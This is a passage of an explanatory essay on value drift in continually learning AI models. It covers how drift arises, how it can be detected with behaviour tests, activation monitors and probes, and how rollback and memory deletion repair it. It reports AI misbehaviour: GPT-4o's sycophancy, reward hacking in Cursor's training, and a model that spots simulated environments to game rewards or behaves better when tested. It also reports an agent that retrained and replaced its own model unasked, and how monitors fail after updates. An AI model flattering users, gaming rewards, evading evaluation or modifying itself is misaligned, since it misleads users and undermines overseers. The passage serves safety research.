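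For example, suppose a flattering answer normally scores 0.4 points less than an honest one on the main signal. User feedback adds 0.3 points to the flattering answer, which is not enough to make it win. A separate change halves the weight of the main signal, reducing the honest answer's lead to 0.2 points. With only one of these changes, the honest answer still wins. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher, so training favours it. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

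OpenAI checked the new model in four ways. Results generally looked good on automated tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety tests concentrated on malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group who tried the model seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy specifically, although OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The company trusted the positive reactions from users over the doubts of its staff, and later called this the wrong decision.

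The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. The ratings had also been part of the training reward, so if training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, that would tend to appear as an improvement in the test. The staff's informal "vibe checks" were more accurate in this case, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) took them as more evidence that the AI industry runs on vibes. Cursor's test has a similar weakness to the A/B test's, to the extent that it measured the same reactions used in training.

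After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The GPT-4o update partly fits the definition of value drift, in that nobody chose the change. It also supports a premise of the argument from live feedback, that users' reactions can push a model consistently in a bad direction. But the change wasn't gradual, and GPT-4o was not learning continually. OpenAI had released five major updates in about a year, each after a separate round of training. The episode therefore can't show whether small changes from frequent updates would accumulate. It does suggest they would be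 harder to notice, because users of a model that became slightly more flattering every five hours would have no obvious before and after to compare.

The cause is also less certain than many retellings suggest. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the change, and didn't report retraining the model without that feedback to check. In some cases it also saw a user's saved memories make sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that they did so generally.

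OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when the A/B results look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help if people eventually tire of flattery, but someone who relies on ChatGPT to agree with him could remain satisfied for years.

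### Microsoft's Tay

The chatbot Tay, a famous example of users corrupting an AI system, reveals little about learning. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and it soon posted racist and sexist messages and denied the Holocaust. In a statement quoted in Fortune (Ingram, 2016), the company said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Peter Lee of Microsoft Research later attributed the posts to a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which the company didn't describe.

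The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that users produced some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words, and that Tay composed others itself. An entry in the AI Incident Database attributes many of the tweets to repetition, and says the public doesn't know whether this ability was built in or learned. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says Tay progressed from parroting users to making original remarks, which would fit learning. But an original reply could also have come from Tay's initial training, or from the conversation it was responding to.

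Microsoft deleted as many as 96,000 tweets, but these sources don't include a count of the repetitions. Tay also had few values to lose. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy pointed out at the time that Microsoft hadn't given Tay any understanding of what was inappropriate. The episode is better evidence that strangers will attack a public chatbot than that learning erodes a model's values.

### Why it is hard to learn from live products

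The public knows about Composer's broken tool calls because Cursor found them, fixed them and chose to write about them. A hack that nobody noticed would not have been reported. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many checkpoints Cursor released without trouble, or how long either bad habit lasted. Their examples show that reward hacking happens in live training, but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

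Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a product is still learning. In December 2026, after the change of name to Grok Build, Cursor's page for Composer still featured the post about live training but didn't state whether the company was updating the current model, Composer 2.5, from users' reactions. A company could also be unaware that one of its own models had changed. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model that powered it without being told to.

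When a company does report a change in behaviour, the cause can be hard to isolate. Developers often release several changes at once, as OpenAI did, and the instructions and software around a model may change along with its weights. A new system prompt reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy before OpenAI restored the old weights. Someone who studied only the model's answers could have mistaken the effect of the prompt for a change in the model itself.

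Long-term comparisons are harder still. An A/B test compares a new version with a recent one for a limited time, and the company then normally retires the version that does worse. After a year of frequent updates, hardly anyone would still be using the original model. If complaints had fallen by 10% over that year, the model might have improved, but users might also have learned to write better requests, or the most dissatisfied might have left. A company could separate these explanations by keeping a random group of customers on the original model throughout, but it probably wouldn't want to give them an outdated product.

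Testing the original and current checkpoints on the same saved requests removes the effect of changing users, but a model may behave differently in a test than with customers. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect when it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks to earn a better reward. Tests on saved requests could therefore indicate a problem that customers never encounter, or miss one that appears only in real use.

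Specialised models might eventually provide better evidence. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would learn from different groups of users. If two organisations started from the same checkpoint and one rewarded speed and the other caution, comparing their models after six months would help show what the feedback had changed. The comparison would be most useful if Cursor assigned some feedback rules at random, because organisations that value caution may also give their models different work.

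## How drift can be detected

When a deployed model keeps learning, the version that was tested for safety may be out of use within hours. The developer therefore has to keep testing, but small changes in a model's values are hard to measure.

### Why a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. When tested before release, it refuses to write malware. Users object to some of its refusals, and many of these users are security professionals with a good reason for asking. The assistant learns that people who object are usually legitimate, so it refuses less often. After six months, the original test results no longer describe its behavior, although nobody attacked it. It may also have learned enough from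 security researchers to help an attacker more than it could at release.

The essay covers only changes to weights, partly because a developer can delete a harmful document from a model's memory. But a test result can also become outdated while the weights stay fixed. For example, Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer requests for malware once its prompt included saved strategies.

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 talk that she updated in 2026, Stephanie Chan pointed out that developers run most safety tests before release, on a model they assume won't change, and that these tests are too expensive to repeat continually. She suggested cheaper methods, such as classifiers that check conversations as they happen, but said that nobody had yet applied them to continual learning and that they probably wouldn't be enough.

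The Oxford initiative proposes four responses: limiting how far a model may drift before it must be retested, logging what it has learned, separating the parts that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn, and certifying it repeatedly. The initiative considers none of these fully developed. Logs would mainly help investigators find the cause of a change after someone had noticed it.

Some evidence supports separating the parts. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained a language model on seven tasks in turn. When the training changed only a built-in memory table, the model's internal response to general mathematics questions shifted by 26%, almost all of it during the first task. When Wu instead trained a single adapter throughout, the shift kept growing and reached 97%. People can also inspect and undo changes to the table. However, the model learned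 difficult tasks less well with the table, and later tasks interfered with earlier ones in it. Wu didn't test refusals.

### How many prompts a test needs

Drift limits and repeated certification both depend on measuring small changes. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests at release, and the developer wants to know if this falls to 98%. That would double the number of harmful requests it accepts. The number of test prompts needed for each checkpoint is

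n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.99 and p₂ is 0.98. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The formula gives about 2,300 prompts. With 400 prompts, the size of the HarmBench test, the developer could reliably detect only a fall of about 3 percentage points.

Frequent updates make drift harder to detect. A developer that releases a checkpoint every five hours releases 1,752 a year. If the test for each checkpoint had a 5% false-alarm rate, the developer would get about 88 false alarms a year even if the model's values never changed. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, it would need a much stricter test, with about 7,500 prompts per checkpoint, or 13 million a year. A large company could probably afford that if software graded the answers.

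Slow drift is a bigger problem. If the refusal rate falls by 0.01 percentage points per checkpoint, it drops by 17.5 points in a year, from 99% to 81.5%. Detecting one step by comparing consecutive checkpoints would take more than 15 million prompts per checkpoint. But after 100 checkpoints, or three weeks, the refusal rate is one point below the original model's, and 2,300 prompts per checkpoint are enough to detect the difference. The developer therefore has to compare every checkpoint with the original to detect slow drift, and with the previous one to find which update caused a sudden change.

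Missed problems accumulate too. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) considers AI systems that carry out statistical analyses and must pass a check before each update. If a check wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, after 14 such versions. With a stricter check that passes 0.5%, the chance still reaches about 50% after 138 such versions. To limit the total risk over the system's life, a developer could, for example, allow the kth check a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of that total. These shares never add up to more than 1, but they shrink with each check, so later checks need more data.

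Testing both versions on the same prompts saves some of this effort, because a prompt that both versions handle identically adds nothing to the difference between them. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a test that uses such comparisons and lets a developer check the results as often as it likes without raising the false-alarm rate above the chosen limit. The test raised no alarms in 2,406 trials where the update had done no harm. The language models in these experiments had at most 1.4 billion weights.

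### Testing the test

These calculations assume that the answers are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checked how a real test performs. He first gave the same questions to an unchanged model twice. On questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would accept more computing access than its task required, 2 of 40 such comparisons showed a significant difference, as expected with a 5% false-alarm rate.

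Most of the noise came from the models, which answer differently each time, so adding new questions would improve the test more than using a better grader. Rewording the same question helps less, because a model tends to answer each version alike. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest change the test could detect was about 3 points in a model that answered consistently and about 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent ones. A single score for all kinds of behaviour can hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary trial covering seven kinds, self-interest changed clearly while the overall score did not change.

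Kaplan then trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful. He tested each copy with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the change in acceptable answers about self-interest, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice, and the share of new medical questions that got a harmful answer.

| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
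|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

A developer that tested the 75% copy only with reasoning on would have passed it, but a customer who then switched reasoning off to save money would have got very different behavior. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. The model rarely reasoned badly and then gave a good answer, so it doesn't seem to have been concealing bad intentions. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it.

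Detecting drift also depends on which model the trained one is compared with. With reasoning off, the copy trained only on correct advice refused harmful requests 31 points less often than the original model. Kaplan used this copy as his baseline to isolate the effect of harmful advice, but a developer that did the same would miss this drop.

### Following a model from checkpoint to checkpoint

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, tried a procedure for monitoring a model as it learns. They trained three small models on three tasks in turn: classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and doing arithmetic. After each task they saved a checkpoint and tested it on all three tasks. They also gave each checkpoint a fixed set of reference prompts that they never used for training.

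On the reference prompts, they compared the checkpoint's probabilities for the next token with the original model's. Their measure, the KL divergence, is

D = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p₀(y)]

where p(y) is the checkpoint's probability for token y and p₀(y) is the original's. They averaged D over all the prompts. It is zero if nothing has changed.

| Model | Average accuracy after each task | Divergence from the original after each task |
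|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 52.2% → 43.8% → 32.0% | 3.0 → 3.7 → 8.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.7% → 57.8% → 48.5% | 0.5 → 0.7 → 3.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 52.4% → 61.0% → 59.1% | 0.5 → 0.4 → 3.3 |

Gemma diverged furthest and lost the most accuracy, but Qwen's divergence rose roughly ninefold after the third task while its accuracy barely fell. Across all the checkpoints, greater divergence went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68). When the tasks were run in reverse order, the correlation was only −0.29, which could easily be chance. Paula and colleagues therefore don't recommend using divergence to set a drift limit yet.

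A small divergence can also hide a large change in behavior. Suppose the original model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, and a later checkpoint does so 98% and 2% of the time. The divergence is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) + 0.02 × ln 2, or about 0.004. The model now accepts twice as many harmful requests, yet the divergence is less than a hundredth of the smallest in the table. A limit loose enough to let a model learn arithmetic would also allow this change.

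The study measured task accuracy, not values, but a developer could use the same procedure with harmful requests and questions about honesty. Cursor already tests each checkpoint before release, so it has the regular schedule this would require.

### Monitoring from inside the model

Behaviour tests need thousands of answers because each answer provides little information. A developer with access to the model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors, which are directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how software can find such a direction from a written description of the trait. Developers can use the direction to flag training examples likely to strengthen the trait, and could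 then keep them out of a learning model's data. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) proposes using a similar measure to detect in real time when a model is drifting from its intended character.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested the approach on hundreds of checkpoints. They used seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction. For each trait, they gave the original model instructions to show it and instructions to do the opposite, and recorded the average activations, h⁺ and h⁻. The trait's direction and a later checkpoint's movement along it are

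d = (h⁺ − h⁻)/‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

shift = (h_later − h_original) · d

where the last two averages come from 115 neutral prompts. The researchers then trained a program to predict from the seven shifts how often a checkpoint would give misaligned answers. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if it did so more than 6% of the time. On datasets the program had not seen, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A single persona vector for "evil" missed 8 and wrongly flagged 64.

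The method takes little compute once the program is trained, but it rarely gives advance warning. Of 24 training runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the behaviour crossed the limit, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. It also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and retraining the program didn't make it reliable. This is a serious weakness for continual learning, because a developer that started monitoring late might use a drifted model as its baseline.

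Activations can also change a lot without any harm. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct medical advice did not make Qwen more self-interested, yet it shifted the model's power-seeking measure about twice as much as the further shift from harmful advice. A large change in activations is therefore a good reason to run behaviour tests, but it is not enough to conclude that a model's values have deteriorated.

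### Whether internal monitors survive updates

A monitor trained on one version of a model can become unreliable when the model is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained simple classifiers called probes on the activations of two models, then updated the models without changing the probes. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of the probes had lost at least 0.05 in AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. After quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, at most 3.3% of the probes had lost that much.

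Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reported a more reassuring result. He trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models, then applied them to chat and reasoning models made from those bases. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in those models, yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test. A probe measures position along its own direction, and a direction rotated by 30 degrees still has 87% of its length along the old one (cos 30° = 0.87).

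The two studies agree more than they seem to. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless questions contain alarming words. Duan used the same prompts for one of his four kinds of probe, and that kind was by far the most stable, with large losses in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for his personal-information probes. Harmful requests may be easy to recognise in any version of a model. But on another test, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts written to sound harmful.

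Duan repaired every damaged probe he tried to, without labelling new examples. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models and calculated a transformation that made the new activations resemble the old ones. This makes sense for a probe that classifies users' requests. But for a monitor like Nghiem and colleagues', which measures how much the model itself has changed, the transformation could erase the change the developer wants to detect. Duan tested only single updates, so his results don't show whether repairs would keep working over hundreds of them.

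Language models used as monitors have a related weakness. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. MINT Lab's *Activation oracles miss the quirk built into their own base model* recounts an experiment in which Fornasiere and colleagues gave models an odd preference for Italian food. An oracle trained on such a model detected the preference about 19% of the time, compared with 65% for an oracle trained on a normal model. An oracle probably learns to ignore whatever is always present in its training. A developer should therefore train its monitors on the original checkpoint, though Fornasiere and colleagues left open whether an oracle trained on an early checkpoint can still interpret a later one's activations.

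### Tests for rigidity

A developer can check whether a model still learns well by training copies of the current and original checkpoints on the same unfamiliar task and comparing how fast they learn, much as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with Vietnamese. None of the methods above would detect a decline in this ability.

Paula and colleagues' procedure includes a simpler measure, the change in accuracy on a task from just before training on it to just after. All three models gained 28 to 33 points on the central bank statements but lost 11 to 21 points on arithmetic, the last task they were trained on. The task or the training settings are more likely causes of this loss than reduced plasticity, because arithmetic caused the largest divergence whether it came first or last. Training the original model on arithmetic would help to separate these explanations.

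Detecting rigid judgment requires a different kind of test, especially in an agent that learns through notes. Chan suggested metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model treats equivalent cases alike. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way day and night. The test still works after the laws change because it compares the car's two responses with each other rather than with a fixed answer.

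A developer can test for entrenchment by changing a detail that should matter. For example, after an agent has approved fifty refund requests made within the deadline, the developer can give it one made a day late, and give the same request to a copy with an empty memory. If only the agent with notes in its memory approves the late request, the notes are probably responsible.

### When models recognise or learn the tests

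A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Kaplan had two other models rate how much his questions looked like tests, and their average rating was 6 out of 7. The self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed as much drift as the others, which is mildly reassuring. But Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

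If a model always behaves slightly better in tests than in real use, comparing two checkpoints cancels some of the error. A model that gets better at recognising tests is more worrying, because its scores could stay steady or improve while its behaviour with customers gets worse. Developers can reduce this risk by taking test cases from real use and including long agent tasks. In one experiment that Kaplan reviews, safety training made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests while it still misbehaved as an agent.

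Both Chan and the Oxford initiative warn that a model that keeps learning might adapt to its evaluations. If it trains on test conversations along with customers' conversations, it could learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Running the tests on a separate copy that never learns from them prevents this. But if the developer keeps choosing among checkpoints by their scores on the same prompts, it will still tend to select models that do well on those prompts in particular. To limit this, the developer can regularly replace some of the prompts, as long as it also tests the original checkpoint on the new ones so that the results stay comparable.

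Agents with external memory are hard to test because their behaviour depends on months of notes, which a tester would have to invent or obtain from real users. Invented notes may be too tidy, and real ones are often private. *ContextEcho* (2026) uses real coding sessions, one of them with 1,242 turns. It takes snapshots of a session at 12 points and asks the model 25 test questions at each. Across 23 models, the average change ranged from an improvement of 0.15 points to a decline of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 3. The scale measures how much the model still sounds like an assistant, so even a large change may not involve its values. The snapshot method could work equally well with questions about honesty or permission.

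### The NIST proof and the EU AI Act

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicised a proof by one of its scientists as an argument for continuous monitoring. According to NIST's announcement, no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt designed to get round a model's rules.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapted Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which some true statements have no proof within a given set of rules. He considered statements of the form "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n". Suppose a checker could prove such a statement about some forbidden prompt. A program could search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then output the prompt. It would need only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large n it would be shorter than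 n. This contradicts the statement, so the checker can't prove it.

The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. The theorem alone doesn't establish that every set of guardrails has a weakness, because a filter that rejected every prompt would be useless but impossible to get past. The conclusion is still plausible for useful systems, because people can phrase a harmful request in endless ways. But it concerns attacks on fixed guardrails and applies to frozen models too. The proof doesn't show that learning makes a model's values drift, or how fast. NIST advises continually searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

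The Oxford initiative argues that current rules, including the EU AI Act, assume a clear line between development and deployment, which is only partly true of the Act. Article 43 requires a provider to repeat the official assessment of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, after a substantial modification. It exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release if the provider planned those changes and documented them in the first assessment. Article 15 also requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later learning. Value drift is by definition unplanned, so the exemption wouldn't cover it, but the provider would have to detect the drift to know that it needed a new assessment.

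## Whether resets and anchors restore a drifted model

A developer who finds that a learning model has become rigid or that its values have drifted has to repair the model while keeping as much useful learning as possible. The two problems need nearly opposite repairs, since a rigid network needs new randomness in its weights and a drifted model needs its earlier values restored.

### Continual backpropagation

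Ordinary training gives a network small random weights at the start and from then on only adjusts them. Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues designed for lost plasticity, keeps adding randomness by replacing the least useful units one at a time. After each adjustment of the weights, it updates a usefulness score u for every unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output, and Σ|w| is the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights, which carry that output to the next layer. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1 contributes 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The factor of 0.99 halves a contribution's effect on the score every 69 updates. A dead unit always outputs zero, so its score falls towards zero.

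The algorithm then multiplies the number of units older than a threshold (100 updates in the ImageNet experiment) by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a running total. Each time the total passes 1, the algorithm subtracts 1 and replaces the lowest-scoring unit older than the threshold. The last layer of the CIFAR-100 network had 512 units, so a rate of 0.00001 meant one replacement about every 200 updates.

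The replacement gets random incoming weights, like those of a new network, and outgoing weights of zero. The zero outgoing weights keep it from changing the network's answers before it has learned anything. They also give it a score of zero, so without the age threshold the algorithm would soon replace it again.

In a longer preprint, Dohare and colleagues used a fuller score for each unit. It counts only how much the unit's output varies around its average, because a constant could replace the average itself. It also divides by the total size of the unit's incoming weights, because a unit with small incoming weights can change its function faster.

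With continual backpropagation, the deep ImageNet network was more accurate on the 5,000th task than on the first, whereas ordinary training eventually left it barely better than a linear network. On CIFAR-100, the previously trained network no longer fell behind a newly initialized one. The simulated ant's performance, which collapsed under ordinary training even when the floor never changed, kept improving for all 50 million steps. The ant's training also included a small penalty on large weights, because without it the results depended heavily on the settings.

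These results cover small networks and their ability to learn the current task. Dohare and colleagues chose not to study how well networks remember earlier tasks, so their experiments show little about how much old knowledge the replacements destroy.

### Shrinking weights, adding noise and resetting layers

Weight decay is a simpler remedy that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual decay setting of 0.1, each update shrinks every weight by 0.01%. A weight that training didn't otherwise change would keep 37% of its size after 10,000 updates. With a decay setting of 1, it would keep less than 0.01%.

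Dohare and colleagues tested a penalty on large weights, which has much the same effect. With it, the ImageNet network kept improving over 5,000 tasks. In the handwriting experiment, though, the penalty only slowed the decline and left more dead units and less diversity than ordinary training. The weights of the network controlling the ant became too small for it to settle on a good way of walking.

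Shrink-and-perturb combines the shrinking with a little random noise in every weight. It almost eliminated the decline in the handwriting experiment but only reduced it on CIFAR-100. Both methods need careful tuning. Dohare and colleagues found that too much noise made the loss of plasticity much worse, while too little had no effect.

Developers can also reset whole layers. Nikishin and colleagues (2022) showed that what a reinforcement learning agent learns early can harm its later learning, so they periodically reset the last layers of its network. The agent keeps its stored experience, and the reset layers can relearn from it. Resetting only the output layer is not always enough. In the ImageNet experiment, Dohare and colleagues cleared the weights leading into the output units before every task, but the network still lost plasticity, so at least some of the damage must have been in earlier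 layers.

### Tests on language models

*FIRE* found that a full reset is poorly suited to language models because they lose too much knowledge. It also reports that a partial reinitialisation balanced old knowledge against new learning without any tuning. The researchers had to tune shrink-and-perturb carefully for the same comparison.

Weight decay has the best evidence in larger models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues pre-trained models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights using different amounts of decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. Models with more decay than the default of 0.1 learned the tasks better. On reasoning tasks, the best setting was 1.0 for models pre-trained on 20 tokens per weight and 0.3 for a model pre-trained on 140 per weight.

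A developer that chooses the model with the lowest prediction error after pre-training may choose one that learns less well from fine-tuning. In the model trained on 140 tokens per weight, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased that error from 2.609 to 2.621 but improved the results after fine-tuning.

The developer sets the decay before pre-training, so this is a way to prevent rigidity rather than cure it. The experiment also involved one round of fine-tuning, not months of continual learning. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the default decay setting, and all their models eventually lost plasticity, even though they also reset the optimiser (the part of the training software that keeps running averages of past adjustments) at every change of language. They suggest stronger decay, replacing inactive units and adding noise as possible remedies, but tested none of them. They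 leave open whether such methods would repair the attention heads that had become too diffuse or too narrow.

### Returning to a tested checkpoint

The surest remedy for value drift in the weights is rollback, or returning to a checkpoint that passed its tests. This restores the old weights exactly but discards everything the model has learned since. OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

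Rollback leaves the cause of the drift in place. In the simple drift equation, with a bias of 0.001 per update and no anchor, a model that returned to its original checkpoint every 100 updates would have an average shift of no more than 0.1. An anchor of 0.01 would give the same limit without rollbacks. But each rollback would discard three weeks of useful learning, and the model would start drifting again the next day unless the developer changed the feedback.

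The developer also has to decide how far back to go. If a single update caused the problem, it can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. About 11 tests are enough to search a year's 1,752 checkpoints. Slow drift has no single update to find. If the refusal rate has fallen by 0.01 percentage points per checkpoint, going back 100 checkpoints recovers only one percentage point. The developer then has to choose between keeping some of the drift and losing months of learning. It could recover some of that learning by saving the training data, removing the harmful feedback and training the old checkpoint on the rest.

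Discarding an adapter is an easier form of rollback. The adapted model's weights are W + BA, so removing the adapter's contribution, BA, restores the original weights W exactly. If each customer has a separate adapter, the developer can discard one without affecting the others. Rollback is harder once the developer has merged the adapter into the main weights and trained them further.

Neither resets nor anchors remove the notes a drifted model may have left in an agent's memory, or the answers that may have entered the next model's training data. Shao and colleagues recommend that developers save every version of a self-changing agent, label the versions known to be safe, and test that they can restore those versions. They didn't test such a rollback themselves.

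### Deleting an agent's memories

When an agent's weights are fixed, deleting its whole memory restores its original behaviour, provided that its instructions and software haven't changed. Deletion can also make the agent considerably less capable. Shao and colleagues' coding agent solved 23 of 50 software problems before it had saved any strategies and 30 afterwards, so deleting them would undo a gain of seven problems. The gain may be smaller on new work if, as seems likely, the strategies came from the same problems.

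The researchers' gentler remedy was to describe the memories as reference material. This didn't change the share of problems solved, but it recovered only about a quarter of the malware refusals the agent had lost. For saved tools, Shao and colleagues propose scanning each tool before the agent stores it and having a model check its safety again before each reuse, but they haven't tested this.

Restoring an agent's instructions while keeping its memories may also not be enough to reverse drift. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this with an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini, whose instructions first described it as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this description with one of a concise, decisive agent and gave the agent messages it could save from a user who wanted quick answers with few caveats. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories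 in place.

A second model graded the agent's advice on five tasks, such as whether to release a software fix that had received only a brief test. On a scale from 1 to 7, its decisive style scored 2.0 originally, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the original description returned. The share of the shift that remained was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The agent's behaviour also matched its restored description poorly, scoring 3.6 compared with 7.0 at the start. An administrator who checked only the description would have thought the agent was back to normal.

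Tallam uses "ratchet" for changes that become harder to reverse as they spread from one part of an agent to another. The experiment only weakly supports this idea. Deleting the memories as well would have recreated the starting condition exactly, because the weights never changed. Tallam also didn't vary how long the agent ran before the restoration, so the result can't show that delay makes repair harder.

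It isn't clear that the remaining shift was a fault, either. One of the user's messages asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. An agent that still followed this request after an administrator edited its description may have been doing its job. Tallam could have tested this by giving the same messages to an agent that had the careful description throughout.

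### Skills that spread their mistakes

Deleting only the bad memories would preserve more learning, but new memories may already have copied their mistakes. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. After each round of work, the agent writes short instructions, called skills. It reads them while solving later tasks, and they also influence the new skills it writes.

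The researchers compared an agent that kept every skill with one that checked each skill before using it. Both worked on the same 50 tasks for five rounds. With only three handwritten skills, the agent solved 46% of the tasks.

| Round | Skills kept without checks | Tasks solved | Skills kept after checks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
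| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Without checks, performance peaked at 105 skills and then fell by 12.3 percentage points. Shang and colleagues interpret the peak as a threshold beyond which new skills do more harm than good. To repair the final collection, they deleted the eight skills they had identified as the original causes, which recovered 1.7 points. Also deleting the skills derived from those eight raised the recovery to 6.7 points, leaving 5.6 points lost. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a program had led to two more skills, which kept causing failures after the researchers deleted the first.

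The skills are text and the model's weights are fixed, so a developer that had saved the collection from round 3 could reload it and should get roughly the same 62%. The developer would lose the 74 skills added since then, but those had done more harm than good overall. Shang and colleagues didn't test this reset, and their claim that the damage is irreversible goes too far. Their result is better evidence that picking out bad skills afterwards is difficult.

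Part of the loss may also have come from the number of skills. An agent with 170 sets of instructions in its prompt might choose badly among them even if each one were sound, and the study didn't test an equally large set of harmless skills. The figures are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals about 30 points wide. The agent made three attempts at each of 50 tasks, so a recovery of 1.7 points amounts to two or three attempts. The researchers rely on the overall shape of the two curves, which is suggestive but doesn't establish a threshold of 105 skills for other agents. On 200 simpler tasks, the agent with all 179 unchecked skills still did better than the agent with three skills, solving 65.5% compared with 57.5%.

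Checking skills before the agent uses them seems more promising. Software first checked the format of each skill. The agent then attempted 14 reserved tasks with and without the skill, and a model checked for false or contradictory advice. A final step kept only skills that improved results when combined with the others. Removing the trial on reserved tasks reduced success the most, from 72% to 62%. The 37 skills that passed raised the agent's success on 25 unseen tasks from 32% to 44%, a gain of three tasks.

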